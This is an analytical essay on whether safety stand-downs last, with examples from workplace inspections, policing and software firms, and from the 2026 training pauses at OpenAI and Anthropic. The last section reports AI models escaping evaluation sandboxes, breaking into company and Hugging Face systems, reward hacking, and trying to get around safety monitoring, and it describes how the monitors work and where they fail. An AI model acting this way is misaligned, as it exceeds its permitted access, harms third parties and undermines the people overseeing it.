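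Part of the gap between 4% and 9% arises because inspectors later visited many workplaces that were not chosen in the lottery. By the fourth year after the lottery, they had visited 78% of the chosen workplaces and 28% of the others, according to Johnson and colleagues. The lottery therefore changed whether inspectors visited at only about half of the workplaces. Dividing 3% by one half gives an effect of about 6% per inspection. The rest of the gap must come from other choices in the analysis, so it would be unwise to quote the 9% alone.

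Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, used a different method to study the same federal programme. OSHA put workplaces on its main list if their injury rate was above a cutoff, so they compared workplaces just above the cutoff with those just below it. In the first calendar year after the inspection period, an inspection led to about 20% fewer injuries that required time off, restricted duties or a job transfer. They found no effect in the following two years, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

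These results conflict less than they seem to. If an inspection cut injuries by 20% for one year and had no effect after that, the average reduction over five years would be about 4%. That matches the result of the analysis the federal team had planned in advance, but is less than half of the published 9%. The comparison is rough because the two teams counted slightly different injuries. The evidence supports a benefit that lasts at least a year, but doesn't establish whether it lasts five years.

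Employers reported the injuries themselves in both federal studies, and some might have reported fewer after an inspection. The California study used workers' compensation claims instead, so under-reporting to the regulator is a less likely explanation for its result.

Li and Singleton's figures also show why a comparison group matters. Workplaces above the cutoff went from 19.1 of these injuries per 100 full-time workers to 9.5 four years later, though only 30% of them had received an inspection under the programme. Someone who looked only at the inspected workplaces before and after could easily have credited OSHA with halving injuries.

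### Police crackdowns

In a police crackdown, officers suddenly increase patrols, arrests or threats of arrest, in one place or for one kind of offence. Lawrence Sherman (1990) reviewed 18 case studies and found that offending fell at first in 15. In most of the long crackdowns the effect began to shrink, sometimes while the extra police were still there. But in five studies with follow-up data, offending stayed lower well after the crackdown ended, and in two of them the reduction after the crackdown lasted longer than the crackdown itself.

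Sherman thought that offenders overestimate the risk of arrest when a crackdown starts and gradually learn how high it really is. They also need time to notice that the police have gone, so some of the benefit continues without further policing. He therefore recommended short crackdowns that move between places at random. The equivalent for safety would be brief, unpredictable stand-downs in different units.

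*Foot Patrol in Violent Crime Hot Spots* (Sorg, Haberman and colleagues, 2013) used data from a randomised experiment in Philadelphia. In 2009, the city's police sent 240 new officers to patrol 60 violent areas on foot, with 60 other areas as controls. Violent crime was 16% lower in areas with 22 weeks of patrols and 20% lower in areas with 12 weeks.

In the areas with 22 weeks of patrols, the difference shrank from about 22% in the first fortnight to 2% in the last. The shorter patrols showed no significant decline while they lasted, which supports Sherman's case for keeping crackdowns short. But the researchers found no significant benefit in the three months after either set of patrols ended. Violent crime in those months was still 11% lower in the areas that had 12 weeks of patrols, but this could be due to chance. Some commanders had kept a few patrols going, which should have made a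 lasting effect easier to find.

These results apply only loosely to a stand-down, because offenders try to avoid the police, while most employees do not want accidents. Still, employees also learn from experience whether anyone notices a skipped check. If managers supervise closely for a month and then stop, staff may take about as long to adjust as Philadelphia's offenders did.

### Swinging between safety and other goals

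Haunschild and colleagues studied a longer cycle, in which drug companies became more cautious after a serious error and then gradually less so. They argue that an error makes a company focus more on safety and less on goals such as innovation and efficiency. As the memory fades, the company returns to those goals, and the new activity eventually leads to another error, restarting the cycle.

Outside pressure eases when the public and the media lose interest, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?* Francisco Polidoro, one of the researchers, added that early success in preventing a repeat gives the company a false sense of security. A stand-down ordered just after an accident therefore starts when attention is highest, so an evaluation a month later would probably overstate how much of the improvement will last.

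Some of the return to other goals is reasonable. Safety+Health's *Why do organizations repeat safety mistakes?* quotes a press release in which Polidoro said that neither goal is necessarily better and that there has to be a compromise. A drug company that stopped developing medicines would avoid errors in new ones, but patients would be worse off. Less attention to safety is a problem only if the danger also returns.

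The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) describes the cycle as occurring across all industries, but the researchers tested it in only one. They had developed the theory from the Challenger and Columbia accidents, so those accidents are not independent support for it.

The effect of a stand-down may also depend on what the company blames for the failure. *Driven to Distraction* argues that failures caused by human error attract so much attention that little is left for other lessons. If so, a stand-down that focuses on one person's mistake could make people less likely to notice a faulty part or an unrealistic schedule.

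### The capability trap

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) explains how an organisation can lose its improvements even if its managers still value them. Output equals the hours people spend on production multiplied by what they produce per hour, which depends on the capability of the process. Maintenance, training and fixing the causes of faults raise capability but take time away from production.

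Managers who need more output can cut the time spent on maintenance. Output rises at once because people spend more hours producing, while capability takes longer to fall. When it does, the organisation falls behind again, and managers cut maintenance further to catch up. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

Suppose a team works 40 hours a week, spending six on upkeep and making ten units in each of the other 34. Six hours of upkeep is just enough to keep productivity steady, and each hour above or below that raises or lowers productivity by 0.25% a week. The team then cuts upkeep to two hours, so productivity falls by 1% a week.

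| Output in units | Six hours of upkeep | Two hours of upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 340 | 380 |
| Week 13 | 340 | 337 |
| Week 26 | 340 | 296 |
| Total for 26 weeks | 8,840 | 8,738 |

The shortcut looks like a success for 12 weeks. By the end of week 24, the team has made fewer units in total than it would have with proper upkeep. After 26 weeks, productivity is down to 7.7 units an hour.

Managers stop production for a week and spend all 40 hours on upkeep, which raises productivity by 8.5%, to about 8.4 units an hour. If the team then goes back to six hours of upkeep a week, it keeps this gain and makes 284 units a week. If it goes back to two hours, it makes 317 units in the first week, but productivity falls back to 7.7 units an hour after about eight weeks. Weekly output is still higher with two hours of upkeep than with six for the first 12 weeks.

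Two months after the halt, the team is no more productive than it was the week before the halt. But without the halt, productivity would have kept falling from 7.7, so the team is still almost 10% more productive than it would have been, and most of the gain remains by that comparison.

Managers can also mistake shortcuts for extra effort. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, managers press for six more hours of productive work per person each week. Employees gain two of those hours by taking fewer breaks and the other four by skipping training and improvement work. The managers see only the six extra hours and conclude that people had been slacking. They think their pressure produced three times as much extra effort as it did.

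Repenning and Sterman based the model on two improvement programmes at a carmaker and report seeing the same pattern in almost all the organisations they studied. They did more than a dozen detailed case studies but had no comparison group like the inspection researchers'. The model also concerns output, so it applies to safety only where skipped upkeep makes accidents more likely. The speed of the decline varies too. Changes in machine yields take a few months to show, while changes in something as complex as product development can take years.

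### Why some gains outlasted the scrutiny

The benefit of workplace inspections lasted longer than that of hospital inspections, but heavier penalties do not explain the difference. Li and Singleton estimate that a federal workplace inspection added about $6,200 in fines on average, whereas a hospital can lose its accreditation.

The prospect of another visit does not explain it well either. Hospitals know that inspectors will return within three years, but a full OSHA inspection normally kept a workplace off the target list for at least two years. A complaint or a serious accident could still bring OSHA inspectors back sooner.

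Repairs are a better explanation. A federal inspection produced about five extra citations for safety violations, and OSHA often reduced the fine if the employer fixed the problem immediately. Li and Singleton found the clearest effects in manufacturing, where inspectors can require physical changes such as guards on machines. The hospitals apparently improved because staff behaved differently that week. But the hospital study covered only three weeks after each visit, so it would have missed the benefit of any repair that took longer.

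The police evidence weakly supports the same conclusion. Philadelphia's patrols relied on the presence of officers. In Richmond, Virginia, police and other city agencies combined a month-long crackdown with a neighbourhood clean-up. *Police-Led Crackdowns and Cleanups* reports that recorded crime in the target area fell by 92% during that month, and that some nearby areas still had significantly less crime up to six months later. The evaluation compared crime before and after the crackdown, so it cannot separate the effect of the clean-up from that of the policing or from an ordinary return to the average.

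As a much lighter measure, OSHA also wrote to workplaces with injury rates above a lower cutoff to tell them that their rates were high by national standards. Li and Singleton compared workplaces just above and just below that cutoff and found that the letters had no measurable effect on safety. A stand-down that consists only of talks is similar to these letters, because people hear that there is a problem but nobody checks whether they have fixed it.

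## Microsoft's 2002 security push and other software freezes

In early 2002 Microsoft stopped developing Windows for about two months so that some 8,500 people could look for security flaws in existing code. It then made security review a permanent requirement for releasing its products. Workplace inspections probably had lasting effects because employers made repairs. Software companies can go further by building a rule into the tools their engineers have to use.

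### Why Microsoft stopped work on Windows

In 2001, two computer worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread through flaws in Microsoft's web server software. Bill Gates, the company's chairman, responded in January 2002 with a memo to all staff about what he called Trustworthy Computing. Microsoft had been sacrificing security for features, and Gates wanted it to put security first, according to MCP Magazine's *Microsoft Exec Trustworthy Computing More than a Slogan* (2002).

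The push began in the last week of January, when about four employees taught everyone who contributed to Windows how to write secure code, filling a 950-seat room ten times. From 1 February, "everyone stopped and focused entirely on security", said Steve Lipner, one of the managers responsible, in CODE Magazine's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*.

Teams started with threat models, in which engineers list what an attacker might want from a piece of software and how the attacker could get it, then check whether anything would prevent that. The teams also reviewed millions of lines of code and attacked their own products in the laboratory. Each file in Windows needed sign-off from an individual developer against a list of criteria. The push therefore had exit criteria, although Microsoft alone judged whether it had met them.

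Lipner told MCP Magazine that the push took 1,400 to 1,500 work-years. That is equal to 8,500 people working full-time for two months, so the halt seems to have been close to complete. Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003) also reported that development of Windows Server 2003 "all but ground to a halt". Microsoft put the cost at about $100 million, or roughly $70,000 per work-year, which Lipner thought was probably too low.

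### From a two-month push to a permanent rule

After pausing feature work for security training, Microsoft began to require a security review of every product before release, according to eWEEK's *Microsoft Security Efforts Just the Beginning*, which called the push a "security stand-down". Office and other products went through similar work as they entered new development cycles.

By 2004 Microsoft had combined these practices into the Security Development Lifecycle, a mandatory process that covers a product from design to release. Teams must model threats, check their code with approved tools and pass a final security review. One of the people who introduced the process recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that product teams often criticised it as it spread through the company. Their complaints suggest that the rules affected how they worked.

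The company also became more willing to delay products over security. Scott Charney, who led the Trustworthy Computing effort, said in eWEEK's *Microsoft Security* that such delays had not been common practice at Microsoft or elsewhere in the industry. This willingness matters because a release review is of little use if managers won't delay a product that fails it.

### Did Windows become more secure?

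The clearest before-and-after comparison is between Windows XP, released a few months before the push, and Windows Vista, developed under the new process. Jeff Jones, a Microsoft security director, counted 119 vulnerabilities disclosed in XP's first year and 66 in Vista's, a fall of 45%.

That difference is too large to be chance, but it is hard to interpret. The count includes only disclosed flaws, so it depends on how hard people looked for them. More researchers were looking by 2007, which would make the real improvement larger than 45%. But few customers had moved to Vista in its first year, so attackers had less reason to study it. The two systems also came out five years apart, and the permanent process may explain more of the improvement than the two-month halt does.

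The push missed serious flaws. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a vulnerability that was also present in Windows Server 2003, which had gone through the full review and gone on sale less than four months earlier. Cherry (2004), an analyst who specialised in Microsoft's operating systems, still concluded that the company's internal reviews were having a "measurable positive impact".

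### The stolen key

In May and June 2023 a hacking group that investigators linked to China read email at 22 organisations through Microsoft's cloud service. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the hackers downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The US government had set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, which included officials and private experts, to investigate major security failures. The Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred".

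The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. A signing key produces the digital tokens that prove to a service that a user has logged in, so anyone with the key can forge them. This key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a second flaw made Microsoft's business email service accept it too. Microsoft could not tell the Board how or when the key had been stolen.

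The key should also have been retired already. Companies regularly replace, or rotate, signing keys so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft rotated its consumer keys by hand and had planned to retire this one in March 2021. But it stopped rotating the keys that year after a major cloud outage was linked to the manual process. It had not finished building an automated system to replace that process, and it had no alarm to alert staff that an old key was still active. Microsoft disabled the key on 24 June 2023, 27 months after its planned retirement.

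This was itself a kind of safety pause. Microsoft halted a risky procedure after an accident, which presumably prevented more outages of the same type. But the procedure protected customers from another danger, and the company set neither an end date for the pause nor conditions for resuming the procedure.

The Board found Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and quoted Gates's memo at length. It concluded that the company had "drifted away from this ethos", which implies that gains from 2002 had faded. The facts only partly support that. The 2002 push was mainly about writing Windows code, whereas key rotation is part of running a cloud service, so the push may never have improved it. The second flaw is better evidence of decline. Engineers had published both types of key in one place without making sure every application could distinguish them, which is the sort of mistake threat modelling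 is supposed to catch.

Other companies had done better in the same period. Google has linked the group behind the 2023 intrusion to attackers who broke into its systems in 2009. After that attack, Google rebuilt its login system so that it records most tokens when it issues them and can reject one it never issued. It also automated key rotation where possible. These changes were still in place when the Board inquired 14 years later. The Board interviewed the companies about their practices but did not test how well those practices worked. Still, its account suggests that automated protection can survive many years of commercial pressure.

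### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, before the Board had finished its review. The Board advised the company to consider giving new features a lower priority until it had made "substantial security improvements". The Board did not define "substantial" and could not enforce the advice.

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reported that the company had put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers on the initiative for 11 months. That is about 31,000 work-years, more than 20 times the effort of the 2002 push. Microsoft called the initiative the largest cybersecurity engineering effort in history. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejected that description because Microsoft had kept developing its core software, which it had stopped doing in 2002. The initiative is clearly larger by work-years, but the objection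 is fair as a point about priorities, since the security work ran alongside Microsoft's rush to add AI to its products.

By July 2026, 32 months after the announcement, three of the initiative's objectives had reached their targets, three were nearly complete and 12 had made significant progress, according to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026). Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) gives more detail:

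| Measure | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| User and device pairs with login protection that resists phishing | 99.97% |
| Separation of login credentials across security boundaries | 98.7% |
| Software build pipelines blocked from unapproved package sources | 83% |
| Unused applications removed | 1.4 million |
| Resources no longer open to the public internet | More than 732,000 |
| Full-time employees who completed mandatory security training | More than 99% |

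Most of these are changes to systems, which should last better than the training. Attackers cannot use an application that Microsoft has removed, although new applications can accumulate. The company similarly wrote that such foundations last only when they are checked by staff continuously, "not periodically audited".

However, these figures come from Microsoft and show how many safeguards it has installed, not whether attackers succeed less often. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members in January 2025, so the body that had criticised Microsoft could not check the company's progress.

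Serious incidents continued after the initiative began. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Russian government hackers had read senior staff's email, and it later found they had also reached some of its source code. The initiative was only two months old, so the breach is weak evidence of whether it worked. In July 2025 attackers broke into many organisations' own SharePoint servers, which store shared documents, through flaws that an earlier Microsoft patch had not fully fixed. That is stronger evidence that problems remained. But Microsoft has more than a billion customers and will be attacked constantly, so a few prominent cases cannot show whether its defences are getting better or worse.

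### LinkedIn's rebuilt release tools

LinkedIn had grown quickly, and by 2011 its engineers were struggling to update a large, tangled application. That November, six months after the company went public, its head of engineering, Kevin Scott, stopped work on new features for two months while engineers rebuilt the tools for testing and releasing code.

Before the freeze, LinkedIn's main releases were typically weeks apart. Afterwards, its engineers could update the site several times a day. The freeze was close to the forced maintenance that Repenning and Sterman's model supports, because the new tools saved time on every later release and gave engineers no reason to go back to the old ones. Most accounts of the freeze come from people who ordered it or took part, and nobody knows how LinkedIn would have done if it had improved the tools gradually.

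The benefit was also limited to the problem LinkedIn chose to fix. Better release tools did not protect badly stored passwords, and in June 2012, a few months after the freeze, millions of users' scrambled passwords appeared online.

### Google's error budgets

Google's engineers developed a way to decide in advance when releases should stop. Each service has a reliability target, and its error budget is the amount of unreliability that target allows. If a service uses up its budget, the team halts ordinary releases and works on reliability until the service meets its target again.

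A target of 99.9% over 30 days allows failure for 0.1% of 43,200 minutes, or about 43 minutes. Suppose a service fails for 30 minutes on day 3 and for 20 minutes on day 12. The total of 50 minutes exceeds the budget, so releases stop on day 12. On day 33 the first failure drops out of the 30-day window, the total falls to 20 minutes, and releases can resume after a three-week freeze.

Managers agree to the rule before they know which release it will delay, so they don't have to argue about whether an outage was bad enough while a deadline approaches. A team with a good record can also take more risks, so its developers have their own reason to care about reliability.

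But a team can meet this exit criterion by waiting. In the example, releases would resume on day 33 even if nobody had fixed anything, because the old failure would drop out of the calculation. The policy works only if engineers use the freeze to make repairs, which is why Google's published example also requires a review of any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget.

The benefit of such a freeze is easy to overestimate. Google's reliability engineers have estimated that changes to running systems cause roughly 70% of outages. If so, a team that releases nothing could see its outages fall by up to 70% without making the service any sturdier, and most of that gain would disappear when releases resumed. A fair measurement has to start after the team returns to its normal rate of changes.

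### Cloudflare's "Code Orange"

Cloudflare's network carries and protects traffic for many websites. On 18 November 2025 it failed for about two hours and ten minutes. On 5 December it failed again for about 25 minutes, affecting 28% of the applications that depend on it. Under a 99.9% target, the November outage alone would have used about three months' error budget.

Each failure began when Cloudflare sent a faulty configuration change to data centres worldwide within seconds. The company already released software in stages, starting with its own employees and stopping automatically if errors appeared, but it had not done the same for configuration changes.

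Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a programme that took priority over all other work and allowed teams to pause that work. The company promised to finish by the end of March 2026. In a follow-up post, also titled *Code Orange*, it reported finishing in April, a few weeks late.

| Promised in December 2025 | Reported on completion |
|---|---|
| Staged releases of configuration changes on all production systems | Staged releases "in most cases", using a new tool that can reverse a bad change automatically |
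| Systems that fail in a controlled way | Critical products keep using the last good settings, or follow a fallback that engineers have chosen |
| Emergency access to tools during an outage | Backup access for 18 key services, and a drill with more than 200 staff on 7 April |

Cloudflare therefore only partly kept its first promise, which covered all systems rather than "most cases." It also wrote mandatory engineering rules to prevent drift and had AI systems check new code against them, neither of which was among its December goals. If the code appears to break a rule, people have to review it again. The company believes that the rules would have stopped both outages, although it wrote them with those outages in mind. Reviewers might also start approving exceptions too easily, as managers at Boeing could.

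The repairs themselves caused an outage. Cloudflare wanted to automate a risky manual task, removing internet addresses that customers no longer wanted it to handle. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the new program was supposed to request a list of addresses awaiting deletion, but because of a bug it received the full list and started deleting everything on it. About 1,100 blocks of addresses, a quarter of those in this service, disappeared from the internet before an engineer stopped the program. Cloudflare took just over six hours to restore them all.

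The program processed customers one at a time, so engineers were able to stop it before it affected all of them. But Cloudflare had released it before finishing the staged tests and automatic recovery meant to protect this system. A team ordered to improve safety quickly can face production pressure of its own.

It is too early to judge how long the improvement will last, and a quieter period was likely anyway after two global failures in less than three weeks. outages.live's *Cloudflare* (2026) recorded a partial failure of the company's customer dashboard and related services on 26 November 2026, but website delivery and security features kept working. A system designed to "fail small" should behave this way, but one incident is weak evidence.

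### Amazon's reported 90-day reset

Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in early March 2026, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. NDTV, citing internal documents seen by Business Insider, reported that the company responded with a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 of its most important systems. Engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it.

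Amazon has disputed parts of the wider story. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that an executive had told staff to expect "controlled friction" in changes to critical systems, and that an early version of an internal document had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that AI had not written the code in any of them. In that one incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI agent took from an outdated internal page. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, but that denial doesn't rule out a requirement that applies to everyone.

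If the report is accurate, the reset was a slowdown, much like the limit on Boeing's production, but it was due to end after 90 days whether or not the systems had become more reliable. Reviews also take staff time, and Amazon had laid off about 30,000 corporate workers between October and January, so the remaining staff may have less time and welcome the end of the second review.

### Do freezes make the next release riskier?

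Many software engineers object that a freeze only delays risk. If developers keep writing code while releases are on hold, their changes accumulate, and the first release afterwards is unusually large.

Suppose a team finishes five changes a day, and each has a 1% chance of causing a failure. If the team releases daily, each release has about a 5% chance of causing at least one failure. If it instead freezes releases for 20 working days and then releases all 100 waiting changes together, that chance is about 63%.

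The freeze creates no new faults in this simple example, because the expected rate is one fault per 100 changes in both cases. But a faulty release is harder to repair after a freeze, because engineers have to search through 100 changes instead of five, and reversing the release removes 99 good changes along with the bad one. Changes can also interfere with each other in untested ways, which would add to the risk.

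Survey data are consistent with the objection. In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim found that software teams that released more often also tended to have fewer failed changes and recover faster. This correlation may exist because skilled teams with good tools are better at both. The survey also compared teams' normal habits, so it does not directly measure what happens after a freeze.

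The objection is strongest against freezes that stop releases but not development, such as retailers' freezes before the Christmas shopping season. It is much weaker against Microsoft's push, because developers stopped writing features and had few new ones waiting to be released at the end. LinkedIn also stopped feature work, and its new tools made later releases smaller.

A freeze can also block changes that protect people. Cloudflare's December outage began when staff changed a security tool to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in widely used software. A total freeze after the November outage would have prevented that failure but left customers exposed to the flaw for longer. To avoid this problem, Google's example policy exempts urgent repairs and security fixes. Microsoft's suspension of key rotation had no such exemption, and the result was far worse than a difficult release.

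Teams can avoid most of the pile-up by restarting in small steps. In the example, the team could release its 100 waiting changes in 20 batches of five, with the same 5% risk for each batch as before the freeze. Cloudflare does something similar in normal operation. In one week in April 2026, it started more than 50 releases of a single system, sending each first to non-paying customers. But working through a backlog this way takes time, just when managers are most eager to make up for the delay.

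## The 2026 training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their work on new AI models several times in 2026 to deal with safety problems. These are the first publicly documented stand-downs at companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. OpenAI paused training twice in about two months, after its models acted outside their test environments. Anthropic froze part of its training system in April, paused some training in the summer, and in November postponed training its next model.

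Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it using rewards for its results. Many tasks require the model to run code, so developers confine it to a sandbox, an isolated system meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside. They also use sandboxes for evaluations, which test what a model can do. If a sandbox fails, a model that is good at hacking can do damage before the company releases it. A training pause is therefore more like stopping experiments at Los Alamos than grounding an aircraft already in passenger service.

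### Anthropic's freeze in April

The earliest stoppage was at Anthropic, which described it on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By spring, staff were creating RL environments faster than they could check them. Each environment combines a task with the tools a model may use and the rules for scoring it. A faulty environment may let a model earn its reward by cheating, which developers call reward hacking. In February, Anthropic had discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking. The company had also accidentally used models' written reasoning in some training runs, which could teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

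In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. Staff rebuilt the underlying software while the people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. They found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, and each repaired environment had to pass a new review before going back into training. This was a code freeze rather than a halt to training, and like LinkedIn's freeze, it produced better tools.

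In the same month, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers also left model training for a time to work on security and safeguards. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. By then, Anthropic had cut the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

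But this work did not properly cover evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during such evaluations. It later found a fourth, from January, before the April work began. These incidents are poor evidence that the work's gains had faded, because one happened before the work and the others happened in an area it did not properly cover. The 737 MAX grounding similarly did not properly cover Boeing's factories.

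The evidence is better for a weakness in the checks on training environments. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use too long. NASA similarly came to pay less attention to foam strikes on the shuttle. Anthropic responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

Anthropic also tested whether faulty environments lead to dangerous behaviour by training a model on 80 of them. In simulations, the model attacked other systems and tried to get around safety monitoring. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations. Removing faulty environments is therefore likely to prevent some dangerous behaviour. But the test used a concentrated set of faulty environments, so it can't show how much harm the April freeze prevented.

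### OpenAI's first pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of their permitted environment during internal cybersecurity evaluations. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI describes the events in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

A much smaller stoppage had already failed. On 5 July, OpenAI's security team began investigating an outage that the models had caused. The team rebuilt the affected system, and the evaluations resumed. By 8 July, the models had regained unauthorized internet access. The team had fixed the faults it knew about without understanding what the models were doing.

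An internal team had noticed some of this behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not see its significance. This resembles the "structural secrecy" that Vaughan found at NASA. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must report a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart.

OpenAI discovered the full extent of the problem after a security alert on 19 July and disclosed its involvement two days later. It immediately stopped its frontier models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It then decided case by case which work could safely resume. In late July, it also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

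A second concern arose on 7 August, when OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the policy required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never paused development over safety before. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically.

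OpenAI's two-week pause had ended by the time it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August, but its largest planned RL run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI wanted more evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved as intended and that its safeguards worked. Many other tasks also had to wait until staff moved them to more secure systems. Work restarted in stages, as it had at Los Alamos, but OpenAI gave priority to safety research rather than to the lowest-risk work.

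### Monitoring after the restart

OpenAI already had automated monitors for many training runs, but it had not applied them to the evaluations where the July incident happened. It now requires them for all RL training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, the requirement covers any use of tools.

The monitors examine a model's internal activity, its actions and its written reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Stopping a dangerous run could therefore take an hour even if everything works as planned. That would still be much faster than in July, when the break-in lasted for days.

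OpenAI estimates that these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face's systems. However, OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors, so the estimate is little evidence of how well they would catch a different kind of misbehaviour. Cloudflare's claim about its new engineering rules had the same weakness.

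Monitoring also requires continuing computing power, adding roughly 20% to what the monitored models use. If OpenAI had a fixed amount of computing power for both, it could do about 17% less of the monitored work (1 − 1/1.2). A company short of computing power will be tempted to monitor less, particularly after a long period without an incident. By contrast, OpenAI has to do most of the work of closing a gap in a sandbox only once.

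Some protection may be much easier to add. In tests after the incident, running OpenAI's models with the standard instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers use could make them more than 100 times less likely to compromise the company's systems. OpenAI had left these protections out of the July evaluations to see what the models could do. It could make them the default for internal work and require approval for exceptions, although some tests would still have to run without them.

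### Anthropic's summer pause

After discovering its own incidents, Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly stopped internal ones. It also paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks while it built a monitor to detect models trying to leave their sandboxes. Most RL training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments remained paused pending manual review or a better monitor.

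On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some RL training for several weeks. The dates suggest that this pause was under way or had just ended when Anthropic made its earlier statement. The two pauses differed in scope, but the episode shows why a company's general assurance is weak evidence about its internal work.

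Anthropic also changed its account of the incidents. In July, it had described them as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe they were attacking simulated systems. In a later assessment, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Better sandboxes would probably have prevented all four incidents, but they would not have corrected these tendencies.

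Anthropic had missed the fourth incident because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, left out some tests with internet access. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity. The second search was broad but automated, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the search flagged.

In a simulation based on the most serious incident, the model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated. Anthropic thinks changes in training may explain part of the improvement, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the pause because it is between different models.

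The new monitors have limits as well. Those that can block an action in real time reliably caught the behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but another set, which reviews models' reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident because Mythos 5 had reasoned that nothing real was at stake. OpenAI's monitors also examine written reasoning, along with other evidence.

### OpenAI's second incident and pause

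On 20 September, an OpenAI model under test reached a chatbot on the public internet, although it was not supposed to have internet access. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, Kahn (2026) reported that the company disclosed the incident on 25 September and again stopped training its most advanced models. It was the first such incident OpenAI had reported since announcing its new safeguards 33 days earlier.

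There may have been another incident. The research firm Transluce AI said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to Kahn's questions about this.

This time OpenAI said it would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap in its network restrictions and doing more red-teaming (attacking its own defences to find weaknesses). Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that AI agents did this testing and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, at most 11 days after the incident, and announced the restart on 23 October.

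OpenAI had also tested its defences by attacking them during the first pause, but evidently missed this gap. Passing such a test shows only that the testers found no way out, and a different model may find one. OpenAI therefore also cut off internet access during frontier training. It will keep this restriction until it judges its other safeguards sufficient, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Bloomberg.

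The restriction should help even if staff become less vigilant. But OpenAI alone decides when to lift it, and because it sells agents that can use the web, it has a commercial reason to let them practise there.

### Why did it happen again?

Drift is the least convincing explanation. It would mean that OpenAI fixed the problem in August and staff then slowly relaxed the new rules. But OpenAI blamed a gap in its controls, and there is no public evidence that anyone relaxed a rule.

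The evidence suggests instead that the repairs were unfinished. On 18 August, OpenAI had only started to apply its stronger security requirements, and many tasks had not yet moved to the new systems. Eight days later, it was still introducing better sandboxes. Kahn also concluded that the earlier improvements had been insufficient.

It is unclear whether the model in the September incident was running on a system that already met the new requirements. If it was, the requirements failed to cover a weakness. If it was not, OpenAI had let the work continue before completing the repair, which would be a stronger reason to criticize its decision to restart.

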